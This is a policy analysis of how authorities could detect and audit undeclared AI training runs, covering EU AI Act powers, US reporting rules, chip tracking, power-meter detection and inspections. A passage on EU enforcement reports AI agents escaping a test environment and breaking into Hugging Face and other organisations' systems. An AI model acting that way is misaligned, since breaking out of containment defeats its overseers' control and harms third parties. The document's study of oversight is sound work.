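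These penalties give a large company good reason to answer, but they are much less useful when the Commission doesn't know whom to ask. An alert must include a contact point for the developer, and requests for information go to the developer of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the panel had evidence of a suspicious data centre but did not know who was training a model there, it could not complete the alert. Suppliers' records exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme, but these articles don't let the Commission demand records from the data centre's owner or its chip supplier unless that company also develops such models.

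The procedure also gives the developer time to delete records. When a request arrives, the developer knows what the Commission suspects, and the AI Office may already have held a "structured dialogue" with it. A company can delete training logs in minutes, and the articles on general-purpose models contain no explicit power to order a developer to preserve its records.

### Access to weights and servers

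*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, fills in some of the practical details. An evaluation can now cover a model's weights (the parameter values that make up the trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it.

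Several of the rules address problems that weapons inspectors have faced. Iran, for example, obtained questions that inspectors were planning to ask. Under the AI rules, the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. When choosing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

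The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if the case is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach. The text does not mention halting a training run, although its wording leaves room for measures other than a sales ban.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years to impose the fine, counted from the breach or from the end of a continuing breach. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it learns that it relied on incomplete or misleading information. This works much like a permanent right of return in arms control, because a false answer can't permanently close a case.

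These rules help the Commission examine a model that it can identify. The infrastructure hosting that model may not be where the company trained it, and the regulation gives officials no right to walk through a data centre to check whether another model is being trained there.

### When can officials enter a building?

The EU added a right of entry in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets AI Office officials enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files during an inspection. It sets no minimum notice for the company, though the AI Office must tell the national authority beforehand.

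If the company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors and can call the police. Some countries also require a court's permission. The judge can check that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot demand the AI Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect is lawful.

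This is close to snap access, but it covers AI systems, meaning finished products, not the underlying models. The European Commission's *Article 75* limits it mainly to products whose maker also developed the model inside them and products that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model would normally be covered.

Suppose the maker of such a chatbot has an office in Dublin and has trained an unreported model at a data centre in Sweden. If the AI Office suspects that the chatbot breaks the rules, it can search the Dublin office. It is doubtful that it could search the Swedish data centre for the unreported model, because the right to inspect is for tasks under the Act's section on AI systems, and the separate section on general-purpose models contains no such right.

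The AI Office could try to argue otherwise, because one sentence allows an investigation when a maker of these products is suspected of any "non-compliance with this Regulation". Officials may also use what they find for any purpose under the Act, so a document found in Dublin about the unreported model could support a separate case. But they would have to come across it during a genuine inspection of the chatbot. If the data centre were in Texas, they could not enter it.

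### Models that never reach the market

An undeclared training run may fall outside the EU AI Act altogether. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as the privacy association IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A developer that trains a very large model and keeps it in the laboratory can therefore argue that it has nothing to report.

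This is hard to reconcile with guidelines that expect companies to give notice at the planning stage. The two are consistent if the company intends to sell the model. If it doesn't, or says it hasn't decided, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied before it could penalise the company for not giving notice.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when the agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A Commission official then said that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* by the Italian news site Punto Informatico. The site expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts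 doubt the Act covers such incidents at all.

Even under the official's reading, the Act covers a laboratory model only once something has gone wrong outside the laboratory, so it would not cover a hidden model that stays inside.

### The first months of enforcement

Before August, the European Commission called technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it would use formal powers only if talks were not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

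The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the initial requests covered how the largest companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The companies answered. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes, including how many had happened, which models were involved, and which incidents took place in Europe.

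Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An AI developer can therefore file an incomplete report in good faith, a problem weapons inspectors rarely face. Iraq, for example, knew what it was leaving out of its declarations.

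Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step, although Punto Informatico already calls the Commission's questions an investigation. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. The letters show that the AI Office was willing to use its formal powers within weeks of getting them. They don't show how it would handle a developer that lied, because both companies had already disclosed the main incidents themselves.

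Staffing may limit what the office can do. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that developers who signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect fewer requests than those who did not. This saves effort, but it means the office gives some companies less attention because they made a promise.

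### Reporting rules in the United States

From 2023 the United States had a federal reporting rule that came closer to covering hidden runs. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. According to Belfield, companies had to notify the government of large training runs, describe how they protected them, share safety test results, and report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs.

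The duty to report data centres was the most useful against concealment, because it let the government check reported training runs against a separate list of facilities. If a company reported a huge new data centre but no training run, officials could ask what the facility was for. A developer that rented its computing power could also have been exposed by the owner's report.

The order had no inspection system to support it. Belfield proposed data-centre audits as a later step, followed "in time" by visits from regulators to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any of this could develop.

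California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its duties begin when a company releases a model or a safety incident occurs. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

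Unlike the EU's rules on marketed models, one Californian duty can cover models that are never sold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state receives only these summaries, and the law gives it no right to enter a data centre to check them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Like California's law, it relies mainly on what developers disclose about their safety practices and incidents, so the state has little to follow up on if a company conceals a training run and has no known incident.

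### Competition raids and chip checks

Under competition law, the European Commission can already enter a company's premises in a surprise "dawn raid" and seize documents, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). It adds that even cases without a raid can involve hundreds of thousands of documents. Orrick predicted that some of these practices would carry over to the AI Act, and the new right to inspect AI products partly bears this out. Agence Europe described the powers in a draft from the member states as comparable to those in competition law.

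Surprise inspections suit undeclared training runs because the evidence is mostly in files, such as budgets, internal messages and logs of chip use. Surprise suited document seizures in Iraq for the same reason.

The Commission could not simply use a dawn raid for this purpose. A raid requires a suspected breach of competition law, such as a cartel, and the Commission can use what it collects only for that investigation. But European companies and courts already deal with surprise inspections in a field where the usual harm is higher prices, so it is hard to argue that such a power would be too intrusive for AI in principle. It would need tighter limits in a data centre, which holds many customers' secrets.

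When a foreign company buys controlled American technology, including advanced AI chips, US officials may visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks usually need the host government's cooperation, and the main penalty for blocking one is that the company loses access to American goods. Under a policy that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in October 2022, if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, the company can face extra restrictions on American exports. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can begin moving the company to a stricter list, which can cut it off from most American technology.

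The United States can press a foreign buyer to accept an inspection by controlling exports of the chips it wants, without a legal right to enter the building or a Security Council vote. This pressure is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs, or one that bought them through smugglers and never appeared in the export records. It can also punish a company for its government's decision to refuse an inspection.

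An end-use check establishes where a chip is, but not what anyone has computed on it. Officials could count every chip in a warehouse and learn nothing about a training run that ended the week before. Belfield suggests comparing inspections with regular reports of chip use, and making future chip purchases depend on compliance.

### Access on the developers' terms

Outsiders also gained some access in 2026 without any legal power to compel it. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face incident in August, and in September AI developers pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. A White House accord with developers is also voluntary.

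Companies have also published a good deal about themselves. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. No regulator had the staff to do this in the time available, and outsiders might never have linked the three incidents to Anthropic.

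The Commission still considered the companies' voluntary information insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Hardwareluxx cites. A company that searches its own records decides which to include and what counts as an incident. When it invites outsiders, it can choose them, limit what they see and end the visit. Iran's invitations to the IAEA in the 1990s had the same defect.

Voluntary access is most informative about events a company has already admitted. An embedded evaluator might also overhear talk of an unreported run, or notice that a large share of the company's chips was being used for something nobody would explain. The contract would determine whether the evaluator could tell a regulator.

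### Which powers could reach an undeclared run?

The table assumes that an authority has a credible tip about a run above the relevant threshold, but no confession from the developer.

| Regime | What the authority could do | Right to enter premises | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU rules on general-purpose models** | Demand documents, designate the model, evaluate it, restrict sales, fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No | It must know the developer, and the model may be outside the Act if it is not for sale |
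| **EU inspections of AI products** | Search offices, copy files, question staff, seal rooms | Yes, in the EU | The inspection must concern a covered product, so evidence of the run would be incidental |
| **EU competition law** | Raid the company and take documents | Yes | It needs a suspected competition breach |
| **California** | Seek penalties for missing or false reports | No | No duty to announce a training run |
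| **New York, from January 2027** | Seek penalties for missing or false reports | No | Much the same as in California |
| **US reporting rule, 2023–25** | Compare reported runs with reported data centres | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| **US chip end-use checks** | Confirm where exported chips are; restrict trade if a government blocks the check | Only with consent | It shows the location of chips, not their use |
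| **Voluntary access** | Ask the developer to admit outsiders | Only by invitation | The developer sets the terms |

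## How could an undeclared training run be detected and audited?

An undeclared training run could take place in a data centre that the authorities know about, where they have to account for what the chips were doing, or in a hidden one, where they have to find the chips first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks, because a developer that wants to break the rules needs only one of them to fail.

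### Looking for hidden data centres

One way to look for an undeclared training run is to track AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and the data centres in Epoch's catalogue held only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. The catalogue concentrates on large sites, so most of the other chips are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has listed.

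Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A real one would probably be much smaller, because the missing chips are unlikely to have a single owner.

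Satellites can help find hidden data centres, mainly by showing how they are cooled. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, yet need the cooling equipment of a far larger one. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because the cooling units for 1,000 H100-equivalents resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

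The 10-megawatt detection limit is uncertain because it comes from one image classifier. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, a range in which the sample had no data centres. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller data centres than a public research project can.

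Electricity records can provide a second clue, if the power company cooperates. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night. However, smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also do this, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

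How much a small hidden site matters depends on the reporting threshold. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take almost ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly eight years to reach California's 10²⁶. A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the EU's rule but could hardly break California's.

Searching for buildings will become less reliable as developers get better at training one model across several smaller sites. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts tracking chips ahead of searching for buildings. New chips are the easiest to track because a single company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. For chips already sold, an authority would have to rely on sales records, inspections and people willing to talk.

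### What a power meter can show

The authority could install its own meter on the incoming power cable of a known data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested in simulation whether readings from such a meter could be used to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model for its users.

Training a large model repeats the same kind of step many times. In each step, thousands of chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results. The cycle takes about a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power also fluctuates during inference, but irregularly, because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

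The rhythm of training drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint, wandering tone:

1. Cut a five-minute power recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
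2. In each frame, measure how far each frequency stands out from the typical level.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that stands out most, with a penalty for every jump in frequency.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score is above a set threshold.

The score is:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty × total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

Training scores highly because one slowly drifting path stays strong throughout. With inference, the best path has to jump between unrelated bursts of noise and loses points for each jump. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

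For each test, the researchers simulated 200 recordings of a data centre with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. Both sets also contained eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. They set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the recordings without the large run triggered a false alarm. The method detected every large run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96 per cent at the most extreme drift. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift.

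A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. When the researchers averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third. A billing meter that records only hourly totals would be useless for this purpose.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. The method still caught at least 95 per cent of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings. The most effective disguise hid 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. But a large run lasts for days or weeks, and evidence from many recordings adds up. When the researchers combined a day's worth, they caught 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise, about half of them within the first hour. Most of the remaining 13 per cent would have escaped the test however long it continued.

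In an experiment with a small language model, the two most effective ways of disguising a training run also required 93 and 267 per cent more computation to reach the same quality. With those increases, a run that would normally take 29 days would take 56 or 106, which would give inspectors more time. The disguise that required more computation was also less effective, since the test caught every such run within six hours. A careful operator would choose the other disguise, and some extra tuning reduced its additional computation to 81 per cent.

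These results are promising, but nobody has reproduced them in a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real power readings. The model in the cost experiment had 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have, and the researchers say they do not know whether the cost would be similar at that scale.

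A more basic limitation is that the meter detects a rhythm that isn't unique to training. Some scientific programs have a similar cycle, and so can inference when a company processes a large batch of requests together. The meter also can't show whether a training run is above the reporting threshold. This matters a great deal for compute reporting, because today's laws allow large training runs as long as developers follow the rules. A training signal from a leading AI company's main cluster would be unsurprising, so the meter would be most useful at a site whose operator claims to do no large-scale training.

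### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters, which is realistic given that Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. One cluster hosts an undeclared training run, and the other 999 are compliant. Each month the detector has a 90 per cent chance of catching the undeclared run and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each compliant cluster.

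The regulator should expect about ten false alarms a month and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Over a year, each honest operator would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* ÷ [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Here *p* is the share of clusters in violation, *d* is the chance of catching a violator and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

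| Situation among 1,000 clusters | False alarms a month | Real alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One violator, 1% false-alarm rate** | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| **One violator, 0.1% false-alarm rate** | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| **Ten violators, 1% false-alarm rate** | 10 | 9 | 48% |
| **One violator, 1% rate, then a second independent check with the same accuracy** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |

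A second check helps most when it can fail for different reasons than the first. Two power meters would both give a false alarm on the same batch of inference. Taking a power reading and then checking it against the operator's job records would work better.

The period a false-alarm rate covers also matters. The 1 per cent rate in the power-meter study applies to each five-minute recording, and a month contains 8,640 of them. A regulator that acted on every alarm would respond to about 86 false ones a month from each honest cluster. The day-long test avoids this because it is designed to keep the false-alarm rate near 0.1 per cent for a whole run, however long the monitoring lasts. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest runs triggered an alarm within a day. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real site could come in groups, for example because of equipment that runs for weeks.

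A one-in-twelve chance justifies asking questions but not accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response in which the authority first asks for an explanation, then checks the suspicious cluster more intensively, and then seeks more intrusive access. It would order chips to be switched off during the investigation only in extreme cases.

As with the EU's requests for information, the first question also warns a guilty developer, so an order to preserve records should arrive no later than the question.

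### Preserving logs and counting chips

An audit of a data centre should begin with the evidence that can disappear fastest. This includes the training code, the checkpoints (snapshots of a model that developers save during training), and the records of which jobs ran on which chips.

Auditors can leave these files in the developer's own storage and record a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a file changes its hash, so the auditors can later check that the developer hasn't altered it. Nobody can reconstruct model weights or code from a hash. A hash can't show that a log was accurate when the auditors hashed it, so later steps have to test that.

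Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data a large model processes for a month would add only around 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a stronger objection than storage costs, because the data may include medical details or state secrets. To protect privacy, the data's owner could store it locally and encrypted, or the auditors could choose a small random sample from a list of hashes without seeing the contents.

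Next, inspectors count the chips. Scher and Thiergart judge this feasible within a year, which makes it one of the most practical methods. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the operator's list and can install cameras to show whether anyone later adds or removes chips. They don't have to log in to any machine, so they see no weights or code. As with managed access in arms control, the operator can escort inspectors and cover unrelated equipment.

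Inspectors don't have to check every server. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If 5 per cent of the servers on the list were missing, a random check of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing server.

The number of chips limits how much computing the site could have done. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide at most 72 million chip-hours. The auditors then have to find out how the developer used those hours.

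### Reconciling power and computing records

Baker and colleagues call the next step compute accounting. Auditors compare the computing that was available with the work that the developer has declared, much as a financial auditor compares a company's income with its bank balance. The simplest version uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

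Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Suppose the developer of the 100,000-chip cluster declares a month's work totalling 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, that work would take about 42 million chip-hours. The cluster's other 30 million chip-hours that month would be enough for about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the EU threshold.

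But the developer's software may have been inefficient. At 25 per cent utilisation, the same declared work would explain 67 of the 72 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the hardware and the task. Auditors may therefore accuse an honest but inefficient company if they assume high utilisation, or miss a large undeclared run if they assume low utilisation.

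Power readings can narrow the range, because a chip that is idle uses less power than one that is busy. Auditors could estimate the total number of operations from the energy used:

total operations ≈ energy used × operations per unit of energy

It is difficult to estimate computation from energy use because the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the task, the chip's temperature and its clock speed. Another option is to compare the pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues write that researchers still have to work out how to model these patterns and develop suitable sensors.

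Compute accounting needs to be more precise for larger clusters. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 100,000-chip cluster performs about 10²⁶ operations a month, so a 10 per cent error in the accounts is as large as an entire run at the EU threshold. Compute accounting can show that a developer has left out a large amount of work, but it can't yet confirm that the developer has reported everything.

This step reveals little about the model. Power readings contain no weights or code, and inspectors can read the meter on site under the operator's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with their own equipment. Checking the declared number of operations is more sensitive, because auditors must examine the model's design and training data. They can do that together with the next step, inside a protected computer system.

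### Rerunning samples of declared training

The accounts are reliable only if the declarations behind them are true. A developer could claim that a permitted job took up most of its chips when it used them for something else. To check such a claim, auditors can choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and see whether they get the same result.

Suppose the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints and 5 per cent of the segments between them are false. Auditors who reran 59 randomly chosen segments, about 0.6 per cent of the training, would have a 95 per cent chance of testing at least one false segment. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, this would still take 1,000 H100s about 17 days, so the auditors would need a large computing cluster of their own.

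This computer also has to protect the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", which the two sides would guard jointly. The auditors would supply and operate the machines to make sure nobody had tampered with the test. The developer would make sure nobody copied its weights or code by controlling everything that leaves the building, which might be only a result of "pass" or "fail".

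An alternative is confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that lets an approved program work on encrypted data without showing it to either side. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But it may not be secure enough for a hostile setting. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this and related technology.

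Rerunning even an honestly reported training run also won't reproduce it exactly, because there are small random differences between chips, so auditors have to decide how close a match is good enough. Researchers have proposed tests for forged training records, but have tried them only in a few experiments. Scher and Thiergart say a data centre that both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

Even a perfect rerun can only confirm work the developer has declared. It helps expose an undeclared run indirectly, by showing how much of the cluster's time the declared work actually used. If auditors find checkpoints from an unreported model, they could use the same method to estimate how much training it received.

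### Interviewing staff

Interviews require no new technology, and a large training run involves many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Data-centre technicians, purchasing staff and suppliers may know something too.

An employee can reveal a violation without knowing about it. For example, an engineer might say that her team used 20,000 chips in March, when the company declared 50,000. Auditors can ask about dates, sites and numbers of chips without asking how the model works. The developer and the authority could agree on the list of topics in advance, which would protect trade secrets and let staff recognise an improper question.

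Baker and colleagues suggest a way for auditors to have an employee check a sensitive declaration. The developer puts the document on a computer whose screen only the employee can see, and the document never leaves that computer. With representatives of both sides in the room, the employee reads it and tells the auditors whether it matches what she knows.

The greater difficulty is that employees fear their employer, much as Iraqi scientists feared their government. One remedy is for the authority to invite each relevant employee to a meeting of the same length in a building it controls, so that the company can't tell who revealed something. Rewards may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Rewards can attract false accusations, so it is safer to pay only when other evidence confirms the claim.

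Nobody knows how reliable interviews would be against a small, loyal team. They may also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know what a company is training.

### Which steps would work today?

Authorities could already preserve records, count chips and interview staff, if the law let them. Compute accounting would give them a rough estimate of whether an undeclared run had taken place. They could not yet rely on rerunning computations in a trusted cluster, or on power meters to prove that training occurred. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't currently verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

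That judgement is deliberately pessimistic, because it concerns rival governments that may use all their resources to deceive each other. A national regulator auditing a company has an easier task, because it can call on courts and police, demand documents from suppliers, and punish false answers. It also doesn't need equipment that two hostile states would both trust. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal from the simpler steps before the more advanced technology is ready.

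### Could inspectors arrive before the run ends?

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Baker and colleagues use a higher peak speed in one of their cost estimates, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which would halve the time. At the slower speed, 500,000 chips would take about six days.

The delays that weapons inspectors have faced look very different on this scale:

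| Delay | Where it comes from | Operations by 100,000 H100s | Progress towards 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **24 hours** | Normal notice for IAEA complementary access | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| **5 days** | Longest wait between warning and entry in a chemical challenge inspection | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| **24 days** | Deadline for disputed sites in the 2015 Iran deal | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 83% |
| **51 days** | From the IAEA's request to its non-compliance finding on North Korea | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Finished after 29 days |

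The Iran deal's 24 days would let a developer complete most of the run that inspectors wanted to examine. Even the five-day wait is too long for a run at the EU threshold, which this cluster would finish in under three days.

The table also assumes, optimistically, that the authority learns of the run on the first day. A power meter might reveal the power-use pattern of training within hours, but a whistleblower might take months to come forward, and a satellite image can show only that a building exists.

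An audit can still be useful after a training run has ended. Developers train models to use them, so the model will normally still exist, and an authority can test it or restrict its sale. But inspectors can no longer observe the training and have to reconstruct it from whatever evidence is left.

### What evidence survives?

Once new data overwrites a chip's memory, the chip looks the same whether it trained a secret model or answered customers' questions. In Iran, by contrast, inspectors found uranium particles years after the nuclear work had stopped.

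| Evidence | Who holds it | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid power readings** | The authority, if it installed a meter beforehand | Survive if somebody recorded them; impossible to recreate |
| **Electricity bills** | The power company | Survive, and show how much energy the site used but not why |
| **Chip sales and deliveries** | Manufacturers, dealers and shippers | Survive, and show how much computing was possible |
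| **Job logs and chip-use records** | The data-centre operator | The operator can delete them in minutes |
| **Checkpoints, code and training data** | The developer | The developer can delete them, though it may want some for later work |
| **The finished model** | The developer | Usually survives, but doesn't show how many tokens it was trained on |
| **What staff remember** | Current and former employees | Lasts for years, though details fade |

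The most durable evidence is held outside the company. Chip sellers and power companies could provide evidence, as Iraq's foreign suppliers did, and a developer can't alter their records. If the developer rented its computing power, the cloud provider would have its own job logs and bills. A developer that owns its data centre controls those records as well as its own, so an outside copy is most valuable in that case.

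The durable evidence is also the least specific. Electricity bills and chip delivery records can show that a company had 100,000 chips and kept them busy in March, but they can't distinguish one unreported run of 10²⁶ FLOP from a month of ordinary inference. Job logs and checkpoints could, but they are the easiest evidence to destroy.

An authority can reduce this problem by collecting small pieces of evidence before it suspects anyone. A meter could store power readings continuously, and developers could send hashes of their job logs to the authority every day. If a log later went missing, its hash would prove that it had existed.

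How long to keep the underlying files is harder to settle. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might protect privacy by storing sensitive data for only a few days if nothing looks wrong. If a tip arrived three months later, that data would already be gone. Job logs and checkpoints contain much less personal information than users' conversations, so developers could keep the logs and checkpoints for a year or more and delete the conversations much sooner.

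## Does compute reporting need snap access, and for how long?

The case for giving an AI authority snap access rests on four claims:

1. A developer can leave a training run out of its reports.
2. Outside signals, such as power use or satellite images, often can't settle whether it did.
3. Some of the best evidence can disappear within minutes.
4. Officials who enter quickly can secure that evidence, or learn something they could not find out from outside.

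If all four are true, a reporting law without a power of entry has a gap that a dishonest developer could use.

### Testing the argument

Weapons inspectors received incomplete declarations from Iraq, North Korea and Syria, and an AI company can leave a training run out of its reports just as easily. It is less clear how often a company would want to. Today's reporting laws permit large runs, so a developer that hides one avoids some safety duties but risks a fine.

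A ban on large training runs would create a much stronger motive to hide them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. Those developers would have the skills to do it again, so a ban would need stronger checks than a reporting rule.

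Remote signals leave doubt, but an authority can resolve it without a visit by asking for job logs, questioning a chip supplier or interviewing staff. Under the draft treaty, if monitors can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off until they can, which gives the owner a strong reason to help. The same rule would be harder to justify under a law that allows large training runs, because a shutdown would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

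The third claim is true of job logs and checkpoints, but less true of other evidence. Officials would also have less need to hurry if developers had to send the authority daily hashes of their logs.

The benefit of quick entry depends on the site. A suspected hidden data centre is simple to check. Scher and colleagues note that anyone inside a data centre can see at once what it is. They suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use about as much power, to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. A short visit would also clear an innocent owner.

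A snap visit to a known data centre is closer to a police search for documents than to a nuclear inspection. Inspectors would find the chips they expected, and racks look the same whatever they are computing. Fast entry helps only if inspectors reach the logs, storage and staff before anyone interferes with them.

The argument therefore supports two fairly narrow powers, to check whether an unlisted building contains a large cluster and to secure records at a listed one.

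### Would continuous monitoring make surprise visits unnecessary?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI agreements: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to catch violations largely on its own. Baker and colleagues list inspections for hidden clusters separately, among 15 supplementary methods, because inspectors first need information from another source about where to look.

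A cluster spread over many small sites, or one on the seabed, may give no such sign. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether monitors could detect underwater data centres by their heat, sound or appearance. Baker and colleagues think people are more likely to reveal a secret one, because few companies have experience building them and anyone who wanted one might have to hire a firm whose staff could talk.

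Surprise visits would add little if all six layers worked. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people are available sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Snap access may therefore be most useful in the early years of a reporting system, while better monitoring is being developed.

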